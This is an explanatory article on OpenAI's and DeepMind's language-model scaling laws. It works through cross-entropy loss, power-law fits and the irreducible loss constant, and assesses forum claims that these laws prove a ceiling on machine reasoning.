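# Do Scaling Laws Show a Limit to Reasoning in Language Models? How to Judge the Claim from OpenAI's and DeepMind's Results

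## Background: how a language model is trained and scored

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a neural network will perform based on the resources used to make it. Researchers find one by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitting a curve to the results. The best-known laws for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come from OpenAI and from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) related a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. In 2022, a DeepMind team fitted a new formula and gave different advice on how to use a given amount of computing power.

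Both teams measured a model's error in predicting the next piece of text. They found that this error falls smoothly as the resources grow, and that each further improvement takes more resources than the one before. Some readers take this as proof that language models will never reason as well as people do, however large they become. Whether that conclusion follows depends largely on how prediction error works.

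### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their training text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), gives an example in which the input is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller probabilities to "your" and "that".

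A program can generate text from these predictions by repeatedly drawing one token from the distribution, adding it to the end of the input and running the model on the result. Question answering works the same way. If the input asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with a cue for an answer, a good model puts a high probability on "Charles", and once "Charles" is in the input, it puts a high probability on "Darwin".

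The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, determine the probabilities. During training, as Vassar College (2025) describes it, the model predicts the next word at each position in a body of text, and a procedure called gradient descent changes the parameters to reduce the error. For each parameter, gradient descent calculates whether a small increase or decrease would have raised the probability of the actual next word, then makes that change. Nobody has to label the data, because the text contains the right answer at every position. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining.

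Some words in a text are much harder to predict than others. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is the word that completes "The square root of 4 is". Predicting it correctly takes a little mathematics, while many other words can be predicted from grammar or a stock phrase alone. The usual measure of error is an average that weights every word equally.

### The loss, worked by hand

That measure is the loss, or average cross-entropy per token. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token as the next one, and the loss on a text is the average over all its tokens.

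Suppose the text is the three-token sentence "Dogs chase cats", and the model gives "Dogs" a probability of 0.1 as an opening word, "chase" 0.2 after "Dogs", and "cats" 0.5 after "Dogs chase". (These are generous figures, picked to make the sums easy.)

| Token | Probability given | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.1 | 2.303 | 3.322 |
| chase | 0.2 | 1.609 | 2.322 |
| cats | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
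| Average | | 1.535 | 2.215 |

So the model's loss on this sentence is 1.535 nats per token. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 1 would add nothing to the total, while one to which it gave 0.01 would add 4.605 nats. Confident mistakes therefore raise the loss sharply, but how the model divided the remaining probability among the wrong tokens doesn't affect it.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, here 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, and such products shrink very fast. In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) calculate that "I want English food" has a probability of 0.000031 under a simple model. Over a long document, the product becomes too small for a computer to store. Logarithms avoid this by turning the multiplication into addition, and they give the same score as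 working from the product. Minus the natural logarithm of 0.01 is 4.605, and a third of that is 1.535.

The two units in the table differ only in the base of the logarithm, which is 2 for bits and *e* for nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) used the name "bits" but called nats "natural units".

The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a code based on that model needs to store it. In lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Lascarides scores a seven-word sentence with a model that predicts each word only from the previous one, and gets a total of 41.3 bits, or about 6 per word. A cruder model that uses only word frequencies gives about 11 bits per word. A code based on the better model could store the sentence in about 42 bits and one based on the cruder model in about 77, compared with 168 in ordinary ASCII.

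Researchers often report perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss in nats, so the loss of 1.535 above becomes a perplexity of about 4.6. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely options. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8 nats. Perplexity is not an error rate. For example, if one outcome has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the best predictor has a perplexity of 1.38. The reciprocal of 1.38 is 0.72, but always choosing the likelier outcome is right 90% of the time.

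To compare models by their losses, researchers must test them on text they did not train on. Otherwise the models' probabilities for that text will be too high, a problem Jurafsky and Martin call data contamination. Kaplan and colleagues set aside about 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for testing. The models must also share a vocabulary and a test text, because loss per token depends on how long the tokens are and how predictable the text is. A model with a loss of 2.0 on one team's data may be better than a model with a loss of 1.9 on another team's.

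### Why the best predictor still has a loss

A model that predicts tosses of a fair coin can do no better than give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. Its loss on every toss is then minus the natural logarithm of 0.5, which is about 0.693 nats, or exactly one bit. Neither more data nor a bigger model will lower this loss.

A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 does worse. Its loss is only 0.105 nats when heads comes up but 2.303 when tails does, which averages 1.204 over many tosses. Of this, 0.693 comes from the coin's randomness and the other 0.511 from the model's incorrect probabilities.

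Shannon called the coin's share of the loss entropy. Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of each outcome's probability, weighted by that probability. It is zero only when the outcome is certain. For a given number of outcomes, it is largest when all are equally likely, so a fair coin has more entropy than any biased one (a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.325 nats). Any predictor's average loss equals the entropy of the source plus a gap that is zero only if the predictor's probabilities match the true ones.

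Written language has entropy too, since a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimated it by asking people to guess a passage letter by letter. In one run, a subject guessed each letter once before hearing the answer, and got 89 of 129 right. In another, the subject kept guessing until correct, and got 79 of 102 characters on the first guess. Most of the errors fell at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. From experiments of the second kind, with up to 100 letters of context, Shannon estimated the entropy of ordinary literary English at roughly one bit per letter. It would be 4.76 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely.

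The estimate is rough. Shannon warned that the figures become more erratic and depend more on the type of text as the context gets longer. The estimate is also in bits per letter, so comparing it with a loss in nats per token requires a conversion. Still, it is fairly safe to say that even an ideal predictor would have a loss above zero on real text. DeepMind's formula includes a constant, E, for the loss that remains however far the model and data grow, but how much we can conclude from its value is a separate question.

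### Parameters, tokens and compute

Scaling laws relate the loss to the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D), and the training compute (C). Training compute is the total arithmetic done during training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

Training compute (C), the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) are related by a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, which Kaplan and colleagues derived by counting operations. To make a prediction, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations for each token. In training, a second pass runs backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N per token, and so 6ND for D tokens.

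A standard training run in the OpenAI experiments updated the parameters 250,000 times, using 524,288 tokens per update, or about 131 billion tokens in total. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so training it on that schedule would take 6 × 1.5 billion × 131 billion, or roughly 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), so the run would take about 14 petaflop/s-days.

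Kaplan and colleagues exclude from N the parameters in the tables that represent individual tokens and their positions, because the trends are cleaner without them. They also ignore some computation that grows with the length of the input, which was small for the models they studied. D counts the tokens processed in training, which equals the size of the dataset only when training goes through the data once. The 131 billion tokens above are nearly six passes through a dataset of 23 billion.

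### Power laws and straight lines

The curves that Kaplan and colleagues fitted are power laws. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. Their formula for model size, which applies when data is plentiful, is

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss in nats. The exponent, 0.076, determines how fast the loss falls. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2 to the power of −0.076, which is 0.95, so the loss drops by about 5%. A tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. For four model sizes within the range of the experiments, the formula gives:

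| Parameters | Predicted loss (nats) | Parameters added | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | | |
| 10 million | 3.37 | 9 million | 0.64 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 90 million | 0.54 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 900 million | 0.45 |

Graphs of scaling laws nearly always have logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 million to 10 million is as wide as the step from 100 million to 1 billion. Each new row of the table therefore moves the point the same distance to the right and, since the loss always shrinks by the same factor, the same distance down, so the points lie on a straight line. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives log L = constant − 0.076 × log N, the equation of a line whose slope is minus the exponent.

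A power law has diminishing returns from its first point onwards, as Kaplan and colleagues say in their discussion, even though it appears as a straight line on a logarithmic graph. A straight line means steady returns only on ordinary axes. In the table, the first 9 million extra parameters lower the loss by about 0.07 nats per million and the last 900 million lower it by about 0.0005 nats per million, yet the line does not bend. Diminishing returns in a newer model may therefore show only that the 2020 law still holds. A line that flattens on the logarithmic graph would be evidence of something worse.

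The fall in loss must flatten eventually, because a plain power law heads towards a loss of zero, which the entropy of text rules out. Kaplan and colleagues accept this but report no sign of levelling off in their own data. Power laws fitted to data often hold only over a limited range. Shannon plotted the frequency of English words against their rank on logarithmic axes and found roughly a straight line, with "the" at 0.071, "of" at 0.034 and the word of rank *n* at about 0.1/*n*. He pointed out that the formula cannot hold indefinitely, since the probabilities would add up to more than one.

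### After pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses. Many then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Both stages change the model's parameters, but in RL the score can depend on whether the final answer is correct rather than on whether each token matches existing text.

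Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer. The model's N parameters stay fixed, and each token takes about 2N operations, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before its answer uses roughly a hundred times as much compute as one that writes 100. A developer can increase any one kind of compute without increasing the others. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 predict the loss on text from pretraining alone.

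## State the claim: four things people mean by a limit to scaling

In internet forum posts from 2025 and 2026, people who claim that scaling has a limit usually say that OpenAI worked out in 2020 how a language model's errors shrink as the model grows, and that DeepMind then proved the errors can never shrink to zero. One poster writes that even with infinite training a model would "never break 1.69% error rate". Another puts the limit at 94% accuracy and adds that the AI companies have always known about it.

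The two figures can't both be right, since an error rate of 1.69% would mean an accuracy of 98.31%. DeepMind found neither of them. The paper behind the claim, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), fits a formula for loss whose constant term, E, is 1.69 nats per token. The formula has no term for accuracy. The paper does report accuracies for DeepMind's model Chinchilla, such as 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but these are one model's scores, not a ceiling. Another forum user objected to the 1.69% post, saying that the paper was about models trained on too little data and doesn't imply a general ceiling.

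Even taken at face value, a score of 98% on hard problems would not show that a machine fails to reason at human level, because few people score that high.

### How loss came to be called an error rate

Welch Labs' YouTube video *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why*, published by December 2024, is one popular account of the curves. In the video's description, Welch Labs asks whether researchers have discovered "an ideal gas law for AI". The blogger alby13 (2024) links to the video in *why cant ai models cross this line* and writes that OpenAI's laws relate "error rates" to compute, model size and dataset size. In the notes *Even scaled model cannot cross the compute efficient frontier*, rhyslwells uses the same phrase and asks whether the rate can be driven to zero.

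Both writers later explain that by "error rate" they mean cross-entropy loss, which can't reach zero on real text. But a reader who stops at the phrase will probably take it to mean the share of wrong answers.

The line in the video's title is also easy to misread. When researchers plot the loss of many training runs against compute, the lowest losses at each level of compute form this line, often called the compute-efficient frontier. No run in the set can fall below it, because the best runs define it. Researchers found by experiment that the line is close to straight on logarithmic axes, and that later models landed near its extension.

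This line slopes downwards. In slides for a physics talk titled *Does the Efficiency Compute Frontier Represent New Physics?*, Gunther (2026) answers no. Gunther models the frontier as a power law with an exponent of 0.05, so a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. A model that cannot cross the line can still move along it with more compute. The line may not be fixed either, since Welch Labs lists two papers that "appear to pass" it.

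### The date of the DeepMind study

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind posted their paper on 29 March 2022, and a version followed at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS the same year. Some forms of the claim misdate the study to 2023, possibly because the foot of the preprint's first page reads "© 2023 DeepMind".

DeepMind appears not to have published a separate study of compute-optimal training in 2023. The nearest match, another team's *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), extended DeepMind's approach to cases where new text runs out and training has to repeat existing text. Across 400 training runs, the loss still fell predictably. The date may also refer to DeepMind's 2023 experiments on whether models generalise beyond their training data and whether they can correct their own reasoning, but neither produced the figure 1.69.

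### What the sceptics infer

The published sceptics do not rely on the 1.69 figure. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has raised the same two objections since 2022: predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law arguably did for computer chips. Marcus (2025) repeats them in a *Fortune* article, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, and argues that events have borne them out. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 with 15 times the compute of Grok 2, but it still made mistakes in basic maths and spelling.

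With an exponent of 0.05, 15 times the compute should lower the loss by only about 13%. A model that improved by that much could easily still make elementary mistakes, so Grok's mistakes don't show that the scaling law failed. They do count against the expectation that 15 times the compute would make a model reliable.

Cal Newport's case is about the pace of progress. *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, his August 2025 *New Yorker* article, argues that pretraining gave large gains up to GPT-4 and then stalled. The main evidence is a press report that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Companies then turned to post-training, the further training and extra answering time that come after pretraining. Newport compares this to tuning a car, which helps but won't turn a Camry into a Ferrari. His own summary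 of the article calls the later gains "much more focused" than the earlier ones.

The 2020 power law has diminishing returns from the start, but Newport also describes it as a hockey stick, a curve on which progress speeds up as models grow. Anyone who expected a hockey stick would have been disappointed even if every model had landed exactly on the OpenAI curve. Showing that the law broke at Orion would require Orion's loss, but the press report was about quality.

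Enthusiasts make similar mistakes. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* criticises believers in AGI (artificial general intelligence) for claims that the mathematics doesn't support, such as exponential improvement on tests from logarithmic increases in compute. The article takes "scaling works" to mean only that the loss keeps falling, which doesn't imply AGI.

### What Gwern infers

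The best-known case for the other side is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern Branwen published after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Gwern defines the strong scaling hypothesis as the view that, once researchers have an architecture that scales, simply training ever larger networks will produce more sophisticated behaviour. Gwern had expected the curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and its loss was close to the value extrapolated from smaller models.

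That result concerns loss, so Gwern needs a further argument to connect it to intelligence. People's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, and knowledge of the world, so a model must learn these to predict the writing well enough. It learns the easy things first. Guessing characters at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character, and knowing how common each letter is reduces this to about 5. Learning spelling, common word pairings and grammar reduces it to 2 or less. Gwern puts human performance at around 0.7 bits per character, and argues that the remaining gap between a good model and a person is mostly reasoning.

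The remaining gains are small in bits. One of Gwern's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned how names relate to pronouns has to choose between "he" and "she" at random, which adds one bit of loss. Spread over the 73 characters of the sentence, that is 0.014 bits per character. A person would notice the wrong pronoun immediately, but the error barely changes the average loss. If Gwern is right, the most valuable learning happens at the flat end of the curve, and a small fall in loss is poor evidence of a small gain in ability.

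GPT-3 cut GPT-2's loss by roughly a quarter, although Gwern says in the essay that it halved the loss. Gwern compared GPT-2's loss in bits (about 3.3) with GPT-3's in nats (1.73). In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3. The correction doesn't hurt the argument much, and may even help it, because GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller change in loss than Gwern thought.

Gwern also lists reasons for doubt. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. A model might use up its capacity memorising facts, or its design might stop it improving while its loss is still well above a person's. OpenAI's 2020 curves could not rule these out, because they showed only how loss fell over the range tested. Gwern's conclusion depends both on loss continuing to fall beyond that range and on what a model has to learn for that to happen.

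### Four claims and what each one needs

"Scaling has a limit" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it says | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Floor claim | The irreducible loss is itself a ceiling on reasoning. | DeepMind's formula holds far beyond the sizes tested. Its constant reflects a weakness in the models. Human-level reasoning needs a loss below that constant. |
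| Cost claim | Returns diminish so fast that human-level reasoning is unaffordable. | The curve does not become steeper. The loss needed for human-level reasoning is far below today's. Cheaper computing and better methods will not close the gap. |
| Pretraining claim | Larger pretraining alone will not yield human-level reasoning. | The loss stops falling too soon or costs too much to lower, or else it can reach a person's level without the model learning to reason. |
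| System claim | No system built on a language model will reason at human level, however people train and equip it. | The pretraining claim is true, and reinforcement learning, inference compute and tools cannot supply what is missing. |

The forum posts make the floor claim. Its weakest premise is that the constant, E, reflects a weakness in the models. Hoffmann and colleagues describe E as the loss of an ideal process, which "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". On that reading, even a perfect predictor would have this loss, so no person could do better. The claim also conflicts with one of Marcus's objections. It assumes that a formula fitted to models of up to 16 billion parameters still holds for an infinitely large one, whereas Marcus warns that such formulas may stop holding.

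Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes a version of the cost argument. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, but they don't change the shape of the scaling curve, so each further improvement still takes exponentially more compute. This is a good reason to doubt that progress can continue at the same pace indefinitely. It is less persuasive about a fixed target such as human-level reasoning, because five years of threefold reductions would cut the compute needed to reach that target by a factor of 243. Whether that is enough depends on how far away the target is, which the scaling laws don't show.

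Marcus and Newport defend the pretraining claim. Marcus mainly argues that prediction is not comprehension, and Newport mainly argues that the gains have slowed. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis comes closest to denying the claim, but Gwern still calls GPT-3 "Not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI, and imagines a much larger model as the core of an agent that learns by reinforcement and plans ahead. Someone could accept the pretraining claim and still expect such an agent to reason as well as a person.

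The system claim is much stronger, and the papers of 2020 and 2022 can't establish it, because their formulas cover only pretraining. Evidence for it has to come from systems with further training and more time to answer. As evidence, Marcus points out that developers demonstrate such systems mostly on maths and coding, where a computer can check the answers and produce plenty of training data, so the results may not carry over to messier problems. The systems also still invent facts and are expensive to run. Marcus therefore concludes that extra answering time is "probably not enough", which is more cautious than the system claim. Marcus also allows that scaling may be part of the solution and, as Newport reports, thinks that new techniques could bring AGI as early as the 2030s.

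If the system claim is true, so is the pretraining claim, but the pretraining claim can be true when the system claim is false. Orion's disappointing results, for instance, are some evidence that larger pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains in 2024, but hardly any evidence about what reinforcement learning can add to a model like Orion.

### Which humans, and at what?

All four claims also depend on what "human-level" means, and people in this debate define it very differently. Newport describes AGI as performing as well as or better than humans on a wide variety of tasks. A system could meet that standard and still fail at things most people find easy. Musk's forecast, which Marcus quotes, was for AI "smarter than any one human", so one person who could still out-reason the system would refute it. Marcus also quotes a commentary on the scaling hypothesis whose standard is beating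 the whole of human civilisation at every cognitive task, which is a standard for superintelligence that no human meets.

Gwern's standard is a model that predicts every text as well as the reader could. It has the advantage of using the same kind of measure as the scaling laws, once we convert bits per character to nats per token. But average loss is an imperfect test of whether a model meets the standard. A model may correctly predict far more names, dates and stock phrases than any person could, and so match a person's average loss while still reasoning worse.

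The forum posts use a stricter standard than any of these, since they treat any permanent error as proof of failure. People make mistakes too, so by that standard even they don't reason at human level. A fair test would specify the problems and the people used for comparison. For example, it could give a system and a group of trained mathematicians the same unseen problems and the same amount of time.

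## Read OpenAI's 2020 curves

OpenAI's paper is the older of the two behind the claim that scaling has a limit, but its formulas have no limit in them, and in each one the loss keeps falling towards zero as long as the resources keep growing. OpenAI's researchers raised a possible limit only as a conjecture, near the end of the paper, where two of the formulas contradict each other.

### What OpenAI measured

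Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting token and position embeddings, and the training text ranged from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. They always measured performance by the loss on text the models had not trained on. They left it to later research to find out whether a lower loss also makes a model better at useful tasks.

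Nearly all the models were Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Their shape hardly affected the loss, which was within 3% for a model with 6 wide layers and one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

The team also tested the models on Wikipedia, books and other web pages. The loss there was a little higher than on WebText2, but as the models grew, it fell at nearly the same rate.

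### The three laws

Each law relates the loss to one resource and assumes that nothing else is holding the model back. Compute (C) is in petaflop/s-days.

| Resource | Loss in nats | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
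| Compute | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

For the parameter law, the team trained models of many sizes on all of WebText2 until the models had nearly stopped improving. For the data law, they trained one model design on smaller and smaller parts of WebText2 and stopped each run when its test loss stopped falling. For the compute law, they compared models of different sizes at each level of compute and took the best one.

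Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power of −0.050, or 0.89, an 11% reduction. To halve the loss, compute has to grow by a factor of 2 to the power of 1/0.050, which is 2²⁰, or about a million. Compute has the smallest exponent because extra compute has to be split between a larger model and more training text.

The factor of a million is imprecise, because a small change in the exponent changes it a lot. Before the team corrected for inefficient batch sizes (the number of tokens per update), the exponent was 0.057, which would make the factor about 190,000. A table in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* by Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) gives an exponent of 0.048 for OpenAI's later GPT-3 runs, which would make the factor 1.9 million. The 11% figure varies much less, with all three exponents giving a fall of between 10% and 12% for each tenfold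 increase.

The law held across the original runs, which covered about eight orders of magnitude of compute, enough for the loss to more than halve. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), extended the range by another two orders of magnitude and found only small deviations from the line. These results don't show whether anyone could afford a further million-fold increase in compute.

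Kaplan and colleagues also combined parameters and data in one formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data, and N_c and D_c are fitted constants. If only the model grows, the data term stays the same and eventually stops the loss from falling. The model then starts to overfit, learning quirks of its training text that don't help with new text. To avoid this, a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data.

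Later tests of this formula have had mixed results. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted it to runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and used it to predict runs with other ratios. The formula explained 50% of the variation on average, compared with 78% for DeepMind's, although part of the shortfall came from fits that got stuck at their starting values. *Skaling* (2026) combines OpenAI's way of coupling parameters and data with DeepMind's exponents, and reports smaller errors than DeepMind's formula in most comparisons.

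### Why the curves have to bend

The compute law gives a loss of 1 nat at 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days and half a nat at a million times that, and the loss keeps falling toward zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that the real loss must level off above zero because text has entropy. They did not know where, but thought the minimum was probably much lower than any loss they had reached. They also had no solid theory of why the laws hold, which made it hard to say when to trust them.

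The lack of a constant in the formulas doesn't mean the team looked for a floor and found none. Over a limited range, a plain power law can look much like a power law with a constant added. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post, plots OpenAI's compute law against DeepMind's later formula, which has a constant. The two curves are similar within a certain range and very different far beyond it.

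### Where two of the laws cross

The contradiction starts from OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Larger models learn more from each token, so Kaplan and colleagues recommended training a very large model and stopping early, when its loss is still about 10% above what it would eventually reach. Under their rule, a lab with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on only about twice the data. The number of parameters N grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the amount of data D grows as roughly C^0.27.

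The data law gives the lowest possible loss for a given number of tokens. If tokens grow as C^0.27, this minimum falls as about C^−0.026 (the exponent is −0.27 × 0.095, rounded to −0.03 in the paper). Under the compute law, the loss falls faster, as C^−0.050. On logarithmic axes, these are two straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one of the laws must fail by that point.

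Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They called these values "highly uncertain" and said they could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The figures are also heavily rounded. Training a model with 10¹² parameters (N) on 10¹² tokens (D) would take 6ND floating-point operations, or about 7 × 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, which is seven times the compute they give.

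*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives two readings of the point where the curves cross. The simplest is that the laws break down at or before it. The bolder reading is that a model at the crossing may have extracted all the reliable information that text contains. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy of text per token, and Transformers would have reached their best possible performance.

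The crossing depends heavily on the rule for dividing compute. The paper gives two slightly different fits for how data should grow. Putting each of them into the laws, and then DeepMind's later rule, gives:

| Growth of training data | Crossing (petaflop/s-days) | Loss there (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| C^0.27, from the paper's appendix | 1.1 × 10⁴ | 1.67 |
| C^0.26 with about twice the data, from the main text | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 1.49 |
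| C^0.50, at 20 tokens per parameter | about 10³⁷ | 0.04 |

*Chinchilla scaling*, by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, describes DeepMind's rule as doubling the training text whenever the model doubles in size. Under this rule, the data line falls almost as steeply as the compute line, so the two meet only at an absurdly large amount of compute. The last row is a rough estimate, because OpenAI fitted its compute law to models that followed a different rule. But the loss at the crossing, 0.04, is far below any plausible entropy of text, so both laws would have failed long before that point.

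So the crossing came mostly from the rule for dividing compute, and the rule was wrong. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the error to the small size of OpenAI's models and the parameters left out of the count. The 2020 paper's own results also hinted at the problem, because they required data to grow as C^0.54 to avoid overfitting. That exponent is about twice the one the paper recommended and close to DeepMind's.

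The match between OpenAI's estimate of 1.7 nats and the 1.69 in DeepMind's formula is probably a coincidence. The two teams used different text, and OpenAI's estimate drops to 1.49 with the other version of the data fit.

Models have since passed the crossing, which is at 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over a third of that. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 23 times the compute at the crossing, which is more than the tenfold margin of error.

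If Transformers reached their best possible performance at 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, the loss could have fallen only about another 5% after GPT-3. Even Newport accepts that GPT-4 was a large improvement on GPT-3. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability and OpenAI has not published a comparable loss for GPT-4.

Henighan and colleagues studied the same contradiction in models of small images and found that changing the exponent for model size by 5% moved the crossing a long way. They also suggested that the loss might follow the slower data law after the crossing. Small models don't learn everything they could from one pass through the data, and larger models learn more from it, so part of the gain from extra compute comes from learning more efficiently. That gain runs out once a model learns nearly all it can from a single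 pass.

*the scaling inconsistency*, a blog post on this argument, calls it "intuitive and appealing" and predicts that data will replace model size as the main constraint. On this account, the loss keeps falling after the crossing, but more slowly. Under OpenAI's rule for dividing compute, each tenfold increase in compute would then lower the loss by about 6% instead of 11%.

### Floors for images, video and mathematics

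In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues trained Transformers on images, video, captioned pictures and maths problems, and fitted the loss on each with a power law plus the missing constant. They estimated each constant twice, once from how the loss fell with model size and once from how it fell with compute.

| Data | Constant from model size (nats per token) | Constant from compute (nats per token) |
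|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 3.13 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 2.21 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| Maths problems | 0.28 | 0.14 |

In the image data, a token is one colour value of one pixel. Henighan and colleagues interpret the constants as estimates of the entropy of the data. They interpret the part of the loss that shrinks with scale as the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This assumes that an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data would learn the true probabilities exactly. If it wouldn't, the constants also include the loss from whatever Transformers can't learn.

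The reading is plausible for images, because the two estimates agree closely and the constant changes with the image format. The smallest images have an estimated entropy of 602 nats each, and models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of that. These models were nearly perfect at predicting images this small, but would need enormous amounts of compute to do the same for larger ones.

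The table lists no constant for language. Even with GPT-3's results, Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy of text. The curve was still too straight to show where it would level off.

Larger models kept getting better at classifying images even as their loss on predicting pixels approached its floor. Henighan and colleagues further trained their models of 32 × 32 images to name the object in a picture. Above about 10 million parameters, the pixel-prediction loss was already levelling off, but the error rate on naming objects kept falling along a straight line on logarithmic axes. They concluded that much of the important information about a picture's content lies in the "last few bits" above the floor. They also acknowledged that learning to predict pixels may have helped mainly by protecting the larger models from overfitting.

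They saw something similar in the GPT-3 family of language models. When asked for 6 times 4, the smallest models gave more probability to small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger models gave more to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave the right answer a high probability. The loss on the right answer fell smoothly with model size, although the behaviour seemed to change in stages.

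### Harder maths problems

The maths experiment is the closest of these to a test of reasoning. The models trained on computer-generated problems in algebra, arithmetic, calculus and other subjects, each with a difficulty level. The team trained them on levels 3 to 10 and tested them on levels 1 to 19, so every problem above level 10 was harder than anything in training. Only the answer tokens counted towards the loss.

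Larger models did better on the harder problems, and the loss fell smoothly with size at each level of difficulty. But a small and a large model with the same loss on the training problems did about equally well on the harder ones. Larger models were better at hard problems only because they had learned the training problems better. All the models got steadily worse as the difficulty rose above 10.

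Here the constant can't be entropy, because a maths problem has one correct answer. A perfect solver would have a loss of zero and, as Henighan and colleagues note, the entropy "should truly vanish". The constants of 0.28 and 0.14, which come from the harder test problems, must instead reflect a weakness in the models or their training, or an error in the fit. An error is quite possible, since one estimate is twice the other and the team warns that a training setting may have distorted the compute curve.

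This is better evidence for the sceptics than anything in the 2020 language curves. These problems have definite answers, so a positive constant could be a real limit on reasoning, whereas on ordinary text it could just be the unpredictability of the text. But the models trained on a narrow set of generated problems, with answers and no worked steps, so the experiment can't show what a model could do with other training or with room to write out its working.

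Loss was also an imperfect measure of maths ability. On two types of probability question, larger models got more answers right than some smaller ones but had a worse loss, so a fit to the loss alone would have suggested that larger models were getting worse at these questions. The team left them out of its main curves because their poor losses would have dominated the results.

### OpenAI's own caution

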